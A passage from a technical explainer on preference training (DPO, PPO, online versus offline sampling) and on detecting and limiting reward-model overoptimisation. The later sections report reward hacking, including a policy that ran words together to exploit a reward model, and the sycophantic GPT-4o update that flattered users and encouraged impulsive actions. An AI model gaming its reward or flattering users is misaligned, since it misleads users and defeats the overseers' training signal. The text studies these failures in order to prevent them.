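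This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the policy is 1.5 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred response and 0.8 times as likely to produce the rejected one. The implied score gap is $0.1\times(\ln1.5-\ln0.8)=0.063$, which corresponds to a 51.6% probability that people will choose the preferred response. A probability of 73% requires a gap of 1 point, so the odds of producing the preferred response rather than the rejected one would have to be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as high as under the reference model. Spread over a few hundred tokens, that takes only a small change to each token's probability.

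DPO trains one network. The comparisons are fixed, so the developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then remove that model from memory. A 7-billion-parameter policy then takes up 112 gigabytes during training.

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it can decrease even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other responses, about which the comparison contains no information. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison prefers the first response to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, but 90% of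 the time it produces the third response, which nobody has judged. PPO can't reach this policy because the KL penalty would be infinite.

They also tested a small artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model scored some unseen responses too highly as well, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

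### When both routes should end at the same policy

In theory, the two routes can be equivalent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under these conditions:

- Both use the same comparisons, the same reference model and the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The reward model can represent exactly those reward functions that some policy implies through $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
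- Training finds the exact optimum at each stage.
- The policy network can represent the best policy.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, however little of the space of responses they cover. The example with three responses doesn't contradict this, because it depends on the reference model giving the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer never does. If the probability were 0.001, a reward model that scored the third response very highly would fit the single comparison just as well, and PPO would then also favour that response. In practice, the methods differ in which of the many equally good fits they find.

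In online training, the reward model labels the fresh samples, but everything it has learned about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons. By information theory, sampling can't add any more information about those preferences, so any advantage over training on the comparisons directly must come from how well each method uses the same data.

### How large the advantage of fresh samples is

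Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made one of the most careful early comparisons in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each method on the same five datasets, each containing at most 60,908 preference comparisons. PPO averaged 0.7 points more than DPO across 11 benchmarks.

| Category | PPO minus DPO, average of five datasets |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
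| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The coding result is the most convincing, because PPO beat DPO on every dataset. The safety result comes almost entirely from one dataset of arena votes, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO scored 79.4. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average across the other four.

The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO averaged 61.0 with the best dataset, UltraFeedback, and 54.7 with the arena votes, a difference nine times the average gap between the algorithms. PPO also lets developers use a reward model larger than the policy. With UltraFeedback, increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53 to 58, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

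Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. They got their best PPO results with large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly followed the policy. DPO was nearly 30 points ahead of PPO in one of Ahmadian's experiments, so the quality of the PPO implementation probably explains much of the disagreement.

A cleaner test uses the same loss for online and offline training and changes only where the responses come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) did this with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced people in labelling four datasets and judging the results. The policies and the learned preference model had 770 million parameters.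 At the same KL divergence from the supervised model, online training generally had a higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so the comparison if anything favoured offline training.

Swamy's team repeated the online-versus-offline experiment in 2025 with DPO, Pythia models and the Reddit summaries. For online training, they sampled 25 responses per prompt and paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The reward model and the policy started from the same supervised model and were trained on the same comparisons, and online and offline training took the same number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used fewer comparisons.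 Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data.

These experiments used small models and language-model judges. Tang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed only slowly as they scaled the policy to 11 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

### Why fresh samples help

The policy keeps changing during online training, so the advantage over offline training may simply come from data that covers a wider variety of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs and training a new policy on them offline. Although only the order had changed, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. The exception was a set of arena votes.

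Better responses did not help either. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, offline training barely improved on the supervised model. It did better when at least one response came from the supervised model, where training started. Resemblance to what the policy currently writes seems to matter more. Coverage is still part of the explanation in some cases. With a loss that trains only on the winner of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. With larger policies, the shuffled data came closer to online results on two of three tasks.

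Lowering the probability of a bad response is useful only if the policy might otherwise produce it. Online training can penalize the policy's own mistakes, while the rejected responses in a fixed dataset often come from other models. RLOO's advantage over best-of-n training is consistent with this, since both use fresh samples but only RLOO learns from the bad ones. The comparison isn't a clean test, because RLOO also uses the size of the score differences. Negative examples can't fully explain the advantage of online sampling, because Tang and colleagues still found one on some datasets with the loss that ignores the losing response.

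They also observed that offline training lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred responses more than online training did. The offline policies learned to tell preferred from rejected responses with 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better text.

**Judging is easier to learn than writing**, because a reward model has to recognise a good summary, while a policy has to get every word right. Swamy and colleagues argue that the comparisons are enough to learn a fairly simple judge, and that reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge, whereas offline training has to search among all policies. In their experiments, ordinary reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than policies trained with DPO, even though both started from the same network. For best-of-n sampling, reward models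 much smaller than the policy worked nearly as well as ones of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task.

If the argument is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy's team tested this in two ways. When they cut the summaries to two words, so there was hardly any writing to do, online training added only about 1 point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches a particular reference summary. A judge would have to memorise that reference, and a policy that had memorised it could write it out. In this case online training added nothing, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped, so the policy still had room to improve.

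The same study found evidence against two other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the result, so fresh samples don't seem to help just by making the optimisation easier. A later round of online training also still helped when everything was trained on a narrow set of responses from a single model. Easier judging is the best supported of the three explanations, but the evidence for it comes from one task. Two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve and give the policy less opportunity to drift away from its data, so the experiment that used them fits the other explanations as well.

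### The cost of generation and samples that lag

Generation takes most of the time in online DPO, as it does in PPO. With responses of up to 512 tokens, Chen and colleagues found that generation took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%. Reusing a random half of the old responses in each round made the policy clearly worse. Regenerating responses only for the 50% to 70% of prompts with the lowest scores gave similar results to regenerating all of them, and training was 1.27 to 1.56 times as fast.

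They chose these prompts because 68.6% of one round's gain in reward had come from prompts in the lower half. Some of that gain is probably luck, since a response that scores unusually low is likely to be followed by a better one even if the policy has not changed. Scores are also offset by prompt, so a low score can reflect the prompt more than the response. Still, choosing these prompts worked better than choosing the same number at random.

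Another way to save time is *asynchronous* training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the policy. In ordinary training, a few very long responses can leave most of the hardware idle until the batch is finished. Asynchronous training keeps both groups of processors busy, but by the time a response is used for training, the policy has been updated one or more times since generating it.

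Training the policy on slightly old samples seems harmless. When Tang and colleagues created this lag by shuffling their online data slightly, performance did not change, but with more shuffling it eventually fell sharply. Their policies were small and trained with IPO, so we can't infer from these results how much lag other setups can tolerate.

The effect of lag depends on the update rule. Plain RLOO assumes that the current policy wrote the responses, so old samples bias its updates. PPO and GRPO adjust for changes in the policy with a probability ratio for each token, provided the software stores the probabilities from generation. This adjustment is incomplete because small changes in token probabilities compound over a response. If each token in a 200-token response has become 1% more likely, every ratio is well within the clipping range, but the whole response is about 7 times as likely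 as before. The instability that Çağatan's team saw after about eight passes over a batch came from the same kind of mismatch.

DPO's loss is valid for responses from any source, which makes it a natural choice when an older version of the model generated the samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a *semi-online* version in which the generating model gets the latest weights every $s$ steps. This is online DPO when $s=1$ and offline DPO if the generating model is never updated, so developers can increase $s$ until the results start to get worse. The same paper notes that GRPO's behaviour with old samples is poorly understood.

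### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of comparisons and little computing power | DPO | Probability moves to responses that nobody compared |
| The comparisons are of text unlike the policy's own | Online DPO or RLOO with a reward model | The reward model may also be inaccurate on the policy's text |
| Enough memory for a reward model but not a value function, one update per batch | RLOO | All tokens in a response share one advantage |
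| As above, but several updates per batch | GRPO | Amplified noise when scores are close together |
| Only one response per prompt is affordable, or some rewards arrive before the end | PPO | More memory and more settings to get right |
| Only supervised fine-tuning software is available | Best-of-n training | Sensitive to overrated responses |
| Samples lag behind the policy | Semi-online DPO | Quality can fall sharply beyond some amount of lag |
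| Very short outputs | DPO | The evidence comes from a single summarisation experiment |

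## Detecting and limiting overoptimisation of the reward model

Training against a reward model can raise the scores while the responses get worse, whichever update rule developers choose. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Why high scores attract errors

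One can think of a reward model's score $s$ as the response's true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the error happens to favour it. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

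where the bars mark averages. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, a response that scores 3 points above average is really only 2 points better than average. That is disappointing but harmless, because quality still rises whenever the score does.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that random error of this kind therefore can't explain the fall in quality they observed in their experiments. They attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer responses were better throughout the labelled data, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher, and it keeps doing so past the point where the extra length helps.

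Huang and colleagues found an extreme case when they reproduced the Reddit summarisation work. Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the supervised model. A summary had at most 53 tokens, so the policy in the second run typically made each token it chose about five times as likely as the supervised model would have. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the rewards of these runs, and their total reward was still higher. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

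The summaries show that the policy had begun running words together, in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward model's training data presumably contained almost nothing like this, because the labelled summaries came from people and ordinary language models. As Huang and colleagues note, nothing was wrong with these runs from an optimisation point of view. It took an outside judge, or someone reading the text, to notice the problem.

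### Measuring the rise and fall with a gold reward model

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, holding back 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n sampling, mostly with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

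A formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.8. Matching the KL divergence of 50 in Huang's first failed run would require an $n$ of about $10^{22}$.

Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. They tried various formulas for the gain in gold score and settled on these two:

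$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first term is the initial gain, and the second is the damage from overoptimisation. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support than a good fit alone, because it was chosen using results only up to $n=1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

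Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{a}{2b},\quad R^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{a^2}{4b},\qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{a/b-1},\quad R^*_{\text{RL}}=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

Take $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-n, and $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ for reinforcement learning. These are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values.

| KL divergence | $n$ needed | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
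|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 400 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 0.47 | 1.34 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | – | – | 1.39 |
| 200 | – | – | 0.99 |

In both the example and the real results, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score peaked higher. A safe KL limit for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL without affecting either the reward model's score or the gold score.

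The formulas also show how much gain is lost by stopping before or after the peak. If $u$ is the distance divided by its value at the peak, the coefficients cancel, and the gain as a fraction of its maximum is $u(1-\ln u)$ for reinforcement learning and $2u-u^2$ for best-of-n.

| KL divergence compared with the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
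| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Stopping somewhat early does little harm, and overshooting by a given factor does more harm than stopping short by the same factor. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it. Best-of-n is much harder to overdo by accident because, in the example, reaching twice the KL at the peak means going from 1,400 samples per prompt to more than 700,000.

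The curves average over many prompts, and scores on single prompts are much more erratic. One question in the dataset was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was an equally odd answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model also has faults, since it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge".

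#### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed nearly constant and $b$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased, which is consistent with larger reward models making smaller errors on unfamiliar text.

More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher score. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

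Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

### What later research has added

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that developers allow, the largest possible gain in quality is

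$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms in the minimum come from separate arguments.

The limit from $K$ applies to selection in general. For any $t>0$, the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and the smallest value of this bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average.

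The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL, since $\ln 10\approx2.3$. The returns diminish quickly. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, so the theory needs testing. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

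For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't distinguish between them. Formulas based on $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%. When the labels had no noise, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit the larger proxies better than $\ln M$. The evidence is good that returns to extra data are slow and logarithmic, whichever of the two formulas is right.

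The result does not give developers a KL limit for PPO, because the value of $p$ is unknown and PPO uses KL much less efficiently than the methods tested. Those methods were best-of-n and a reweighting of samples that approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work. They also cite research that found the same rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

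A gold model also can't reveal errors in the labels, which may occur when a labeller chooses a response that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. The best-known failure in training a deployed chatbot was closer to this kind of error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

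OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory was used and how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

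Adding users' ratings to the reward can make training favour flattery even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank response. If users' ratings get 40% of the weight and the primary signal gets 60%, the flattering response scores $0.4\times2-0.6\times1=0.2$ points higher overall.

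Several checks before release failed to stop the update:

- OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no instructions to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

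OpenAI went ahead because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether users liked a response in the moment, so a policy trained to please users would do well on both. A check on overoptimisation needs to come from a different source than the reward. The expert testers were such a source, but OpenAI had no rule that gave their impressions enough weight to stop a release.

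Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and that it planned to give hands-on testing more weight and offer an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

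OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its account does not show how much each contributed. The thumbs-up signal is a likely but unproven cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI reported that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it found no evidence of a broad effect.

### Strengthening the KL penalty

In Çağatan's RLHF experiment, removing the KL penalty made the policy somewhat worse at following exact instructions. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping. Runs with different coefficients followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them settle earlier on it. At a given KL divergence, penalised runs reached higher proxy scores with no measurable gain in gold score, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warned that this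 finding could depend heavily on other training settings.

A penalty is still convenient because developers can set it in advance and it works without supervision, but it is less reliable than an explicit limit on KL. How far the policy drifts depends on how much extra reward the drift brings. If the reward model overrates some text enough, the policy will produce that text despite a large penalty, as happened in Huang's two runs.

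#### Whether a KL limit also blocks real improvement

A KL penalty can discourage improvements, since the best responses may be ones the starting policy hardly ever writes. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the change was good. Suppose the starting policy produces a much better kind of answer once in a million attempts. Making it the usual answer adds about $\ln 10^6\approx13.8$ units of KL, which is a penalty of 0.69 points at a coefficient of 0.05. The penalty is the same for a harmful trick that is equally rare.

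The KL penalty can also preserve the reference model's faults. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for any two responses with equal rewards. Suppose an automatic check passes correct answers but also some wrong ones. If the reference model gives correct answers 40% of the time and wrong answers that pass 10% of the time, this policy's true accuracy can't exceed 80%, whatever the penalty coefficient. Training without the penalty might do better or worse.

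*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained models on rewards from an automatic check that accepted some wrong answers. In one setting where training was suppressing the wrong answers by itself, raising the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten runs. According to the study, the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty.

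Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and that some recent recipes have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. But they warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

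The objection holds, but it is weaker for a learned preference reward than for a check on mathematical answers. An answer that passes a good check is usually right, even if it looks unusual, whereas a reward model's high score for an unusual response is weaker evidence because the model was trained on little text like it. Developers who suspect that the limit is too tight can relax it in stages and have people judge the policy after each stage.

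A *reference reset* also relaxes the limit, by replacing the reference model with the current policy during a run. Some developers do the same between rounds. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets led to policies whose outputs the reward model scored more accurately. Developers who use resets need a copy of the original model to measure the total drift.

### Stopping early on fresh human judgements

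Developers can have people compare the policy's responses with the starting model's at several points in the run, then keep the version people like best. This measures human preference directly and requires no assumption about the kind of error in the reward model. It takes time and more labels, and it can't remove a bias that the judges share with the people who labelled the training data.

Gao's curves are flat enough near the peak that developers need to save only a few copies of the policy. Suppose they save one each time the KL divergence doubles, at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. If the peak lies within that range, at least one copy is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of it in KL, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning implies that this copy achieves at least 98% of the best possible gain.

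With 400 judgements per copy, or 2,000 in all, each win rate is accurate to about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse like the one in Huang's two runs, but not to tell which of two copies near the top is better. By the same formula, though, the choice between them hardly matters. The 98% figure assumes that Gao's formula fits the new run. A sudden failure between two copies would break that assumption, so the developers should also read samples from in between.

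Judging fresh samples shows developers when to stop training, but training further helps only if they improve the reward model, which usually requires new comparisons.

### Larger and averaged reward models

Gao's results favour larger reward models, and Wang's team found them more reliable on unfamiliar responses when developing Nemotron-Cascade. But the benefit can be small in PPO runs. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the gain from best-of-n sampling increased from 5.8 points to 10.3, while the overall average with PPO rose by only 0.6 points.

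More varied data did not reliably help either. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for one trained only on UltraFeedback. Yet the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model averaged slightly lower on benchmarks, at 61.6 compared with 62.2. These averages were measured at the end of training, so they don't show how far each policy could have been optimised before its quality fell.

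An *ensemble* uses several reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong. Suppose three reward models score one response 5, 1 and 0, and another 2, 2 and 2. Both average 2, but the second ranks higher under a cautious rule that uses the lowest score. Other rules subtract an amount that grows with the disagreement. Each reward model can have a different offset for every prompt, so the developers should first subtract each model's average score for that prompt. Otherwise, some of the apparent disagreement will only reflect the offsets.

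*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking in earlier experiments with a gold reward model, but policies still exploited misleading features on which all the members agreed. This is expected when the members learn from the same labels. If annotators usually preferred formatted answers, every member will probably overrate formatting.

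Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and scoring. Averaging the weights of several reward models that started from the same pretrained model takes less compute, because only one network has to be run. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite research in which a weight-averaged model did better on unfamiliar data than an ensemble that combined separate predictions.

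### Correcting for length

Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, policies wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones. Developers can discourage this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token, but the amount is hard to choose.

Suppose that among responses to the same prompts, the score rises by 0.01 points per token. Subtracting 0.01 points per token removes the correlation between score and length. But if half of that rise exists because longer answers contain more useful information, training on the corrected reward makes good answers too short. The padded rewrites used to test reward models give a better estimate of how much length alone raises the score.

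The result is also easy to misjudge. Shorter responses may win fewer comparisons only because the judge favours longer text, as may have happened in Huang's runs with reward whitening. Even a well-chosen correction addresses only one known bias, and the policy can still exploit the others.

### Bounded rewards

A very high score is more often a sign of error than of extraordinary quality, so some methods limit how much it can earn. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference between a response's score and that of a reference response through the sigmoid function, and averages the result over $m$ reference responses to the same prompt:

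$$r_{\text{bounded}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The sigmoid of the difference between a response's reward and a reference response's reward is, by the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Taking the difference also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt.

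A response that scores 3 points above a single reference gets a reward of 0.95, and one that scores 10 points above it gets almost exactly 1. The extra 7 points add less than 0.05 to the reward, so there is little benefit in finding text with an absurdly high score.

Bounding the reward also limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point. Under the KL-penalised objective, a policy scores higher than the starting policy only if its gain in reward exceeds its KL penalty. If the reward is capped at 1 and the starting policy earns 0.5 on average, no policy can gain more than 0.5. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, any policy with a divergence above 10 therefore scores lower than the starting policy, which includes policies with divergences of 50 and 85. Developers who switch to a bounded reward without lowering the coefficient may therefore prevent useful learning.

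Bounding the reward doesn't correct the ranking, so if the reward model scores a bad response above a good one, the bad response still gets a higher reward. Once most responses score well above the references, their bounded rewards are nearly equal, and the low variance slows training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge these small differences again and undo part of the protection.

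### Robust training

Several recent methods try to make training less sensitive to errors that nobody has identified. Ono and colleagues start from the fact that an update does most harm when the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong, since training then makes a bad response more likely. They ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before the sign flipped. The score is $w\cdot h+b$, so a response's advantage over the average of its group is $A_j=w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, and the smallest change in $w$ that can reverse it has length

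$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, with $\epsilon$ chosen from the values in the current batch. Suppose $\epsilon=0.1$ and two responses each have a hidden state at distance 2 from the group's average. If the first has an advantage of 0.5, then $\Delta=0.5/2=0.25$ and the multiplier is 0.6. If the second has an advantage of 0.1, then $\Delta=0.1/2=0.05$ and the multiplier is −1, which reverses the update because the method doesn't cut the multiplier off at zero. The multiplier is therefore lowest for responses that have a small advantage and a hidden state far from the group's average.

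Ono and colleagues tested this method on Reddit summaries and general instructions, with a gold reward model as the judge. In most settings the method had a higher win rate than the alternatives, including an ensemble. It needs neither extra reward models nor the original comparisons. It is best suited to cases where the reward model is uncertain. It offers little protection against confident errors, because a response that the reward model overrates by a wide margin has a large $\Delta$ and keeps almost its full weight.

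Ackermann and colleagues use a different property of the reward. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong, so a policy that sits on a sharp peak of the reward is likely to be exploiting an error. Large policy gradients are a sign of such peaks. Their method maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ the strength of the second term. The software estimates the gradient of that term by computing the ordinary gradient twice, with slightly different weights. In RLHF, GPT judges preferred the resulting policies to those trained with a KL penalty. In mathematics tasks, the method stopped the policy from exploiting a language-model judge.

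The theory behind this method assumes continuous actions, but a language model's tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also say they have not shown that the method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A bias towards longer responses may well produce such a region, because each extra sentence changes the score only slightly.

Mandal and colleagues address the related problem that the prompts people send differ from those in the preference data. At each step, their method gives more weight to the comparisons that the reward model predicts worst. In a batch of ten comparisons with an allowed shift of 10%, the hardest one counts double and the easiest is ignored. In policy training, the method likewise gives more weight to the prompts that earn the lowest rewards. It made reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters more accurate on unfamiliar data on average, with much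 larger gains on reasoning. Mandal and colleagues did not test whether it delays overoptimisation. The method also gives more weight to comparisons with mistaken labels, since these are among the hardest to predict.

No single remedy works against every kind of error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues for combining limits on drift with changes to the reward, because limiting drift doesn't fix a bad reward and a reshaped reward still fails under very aggressive optimisation. For most projects, it is sensible to start with a moderate KL penalty and human evaluation of several checkpoints. Methods that add settings to tune can wait until a particular failure appears.

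### What to watch during a run

Developers can't detect overoptimisation from the reward alone, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error in the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Other signals are easier to collect, and developers can record them at every batch: the reward model's score separate from the KL penalty, the KL divergence, response length and gradient size. In one of Ackermann's runs, a small policy learned to exploit a language-model judge, and the gradient grew just as true accuracy collapsed.

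Reading samples is still the quickest way to identify the cause. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Anyone who read a few dozen responses from a policy that exploited this would probably notice. The same study found that the policy's hidden states looked clearly different for overoptimised and normal responses, which might make automatic detection possible. Its illustration compares only eight responses of each kind, so a detector based on this difference still needs research and testing.

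| Signal | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
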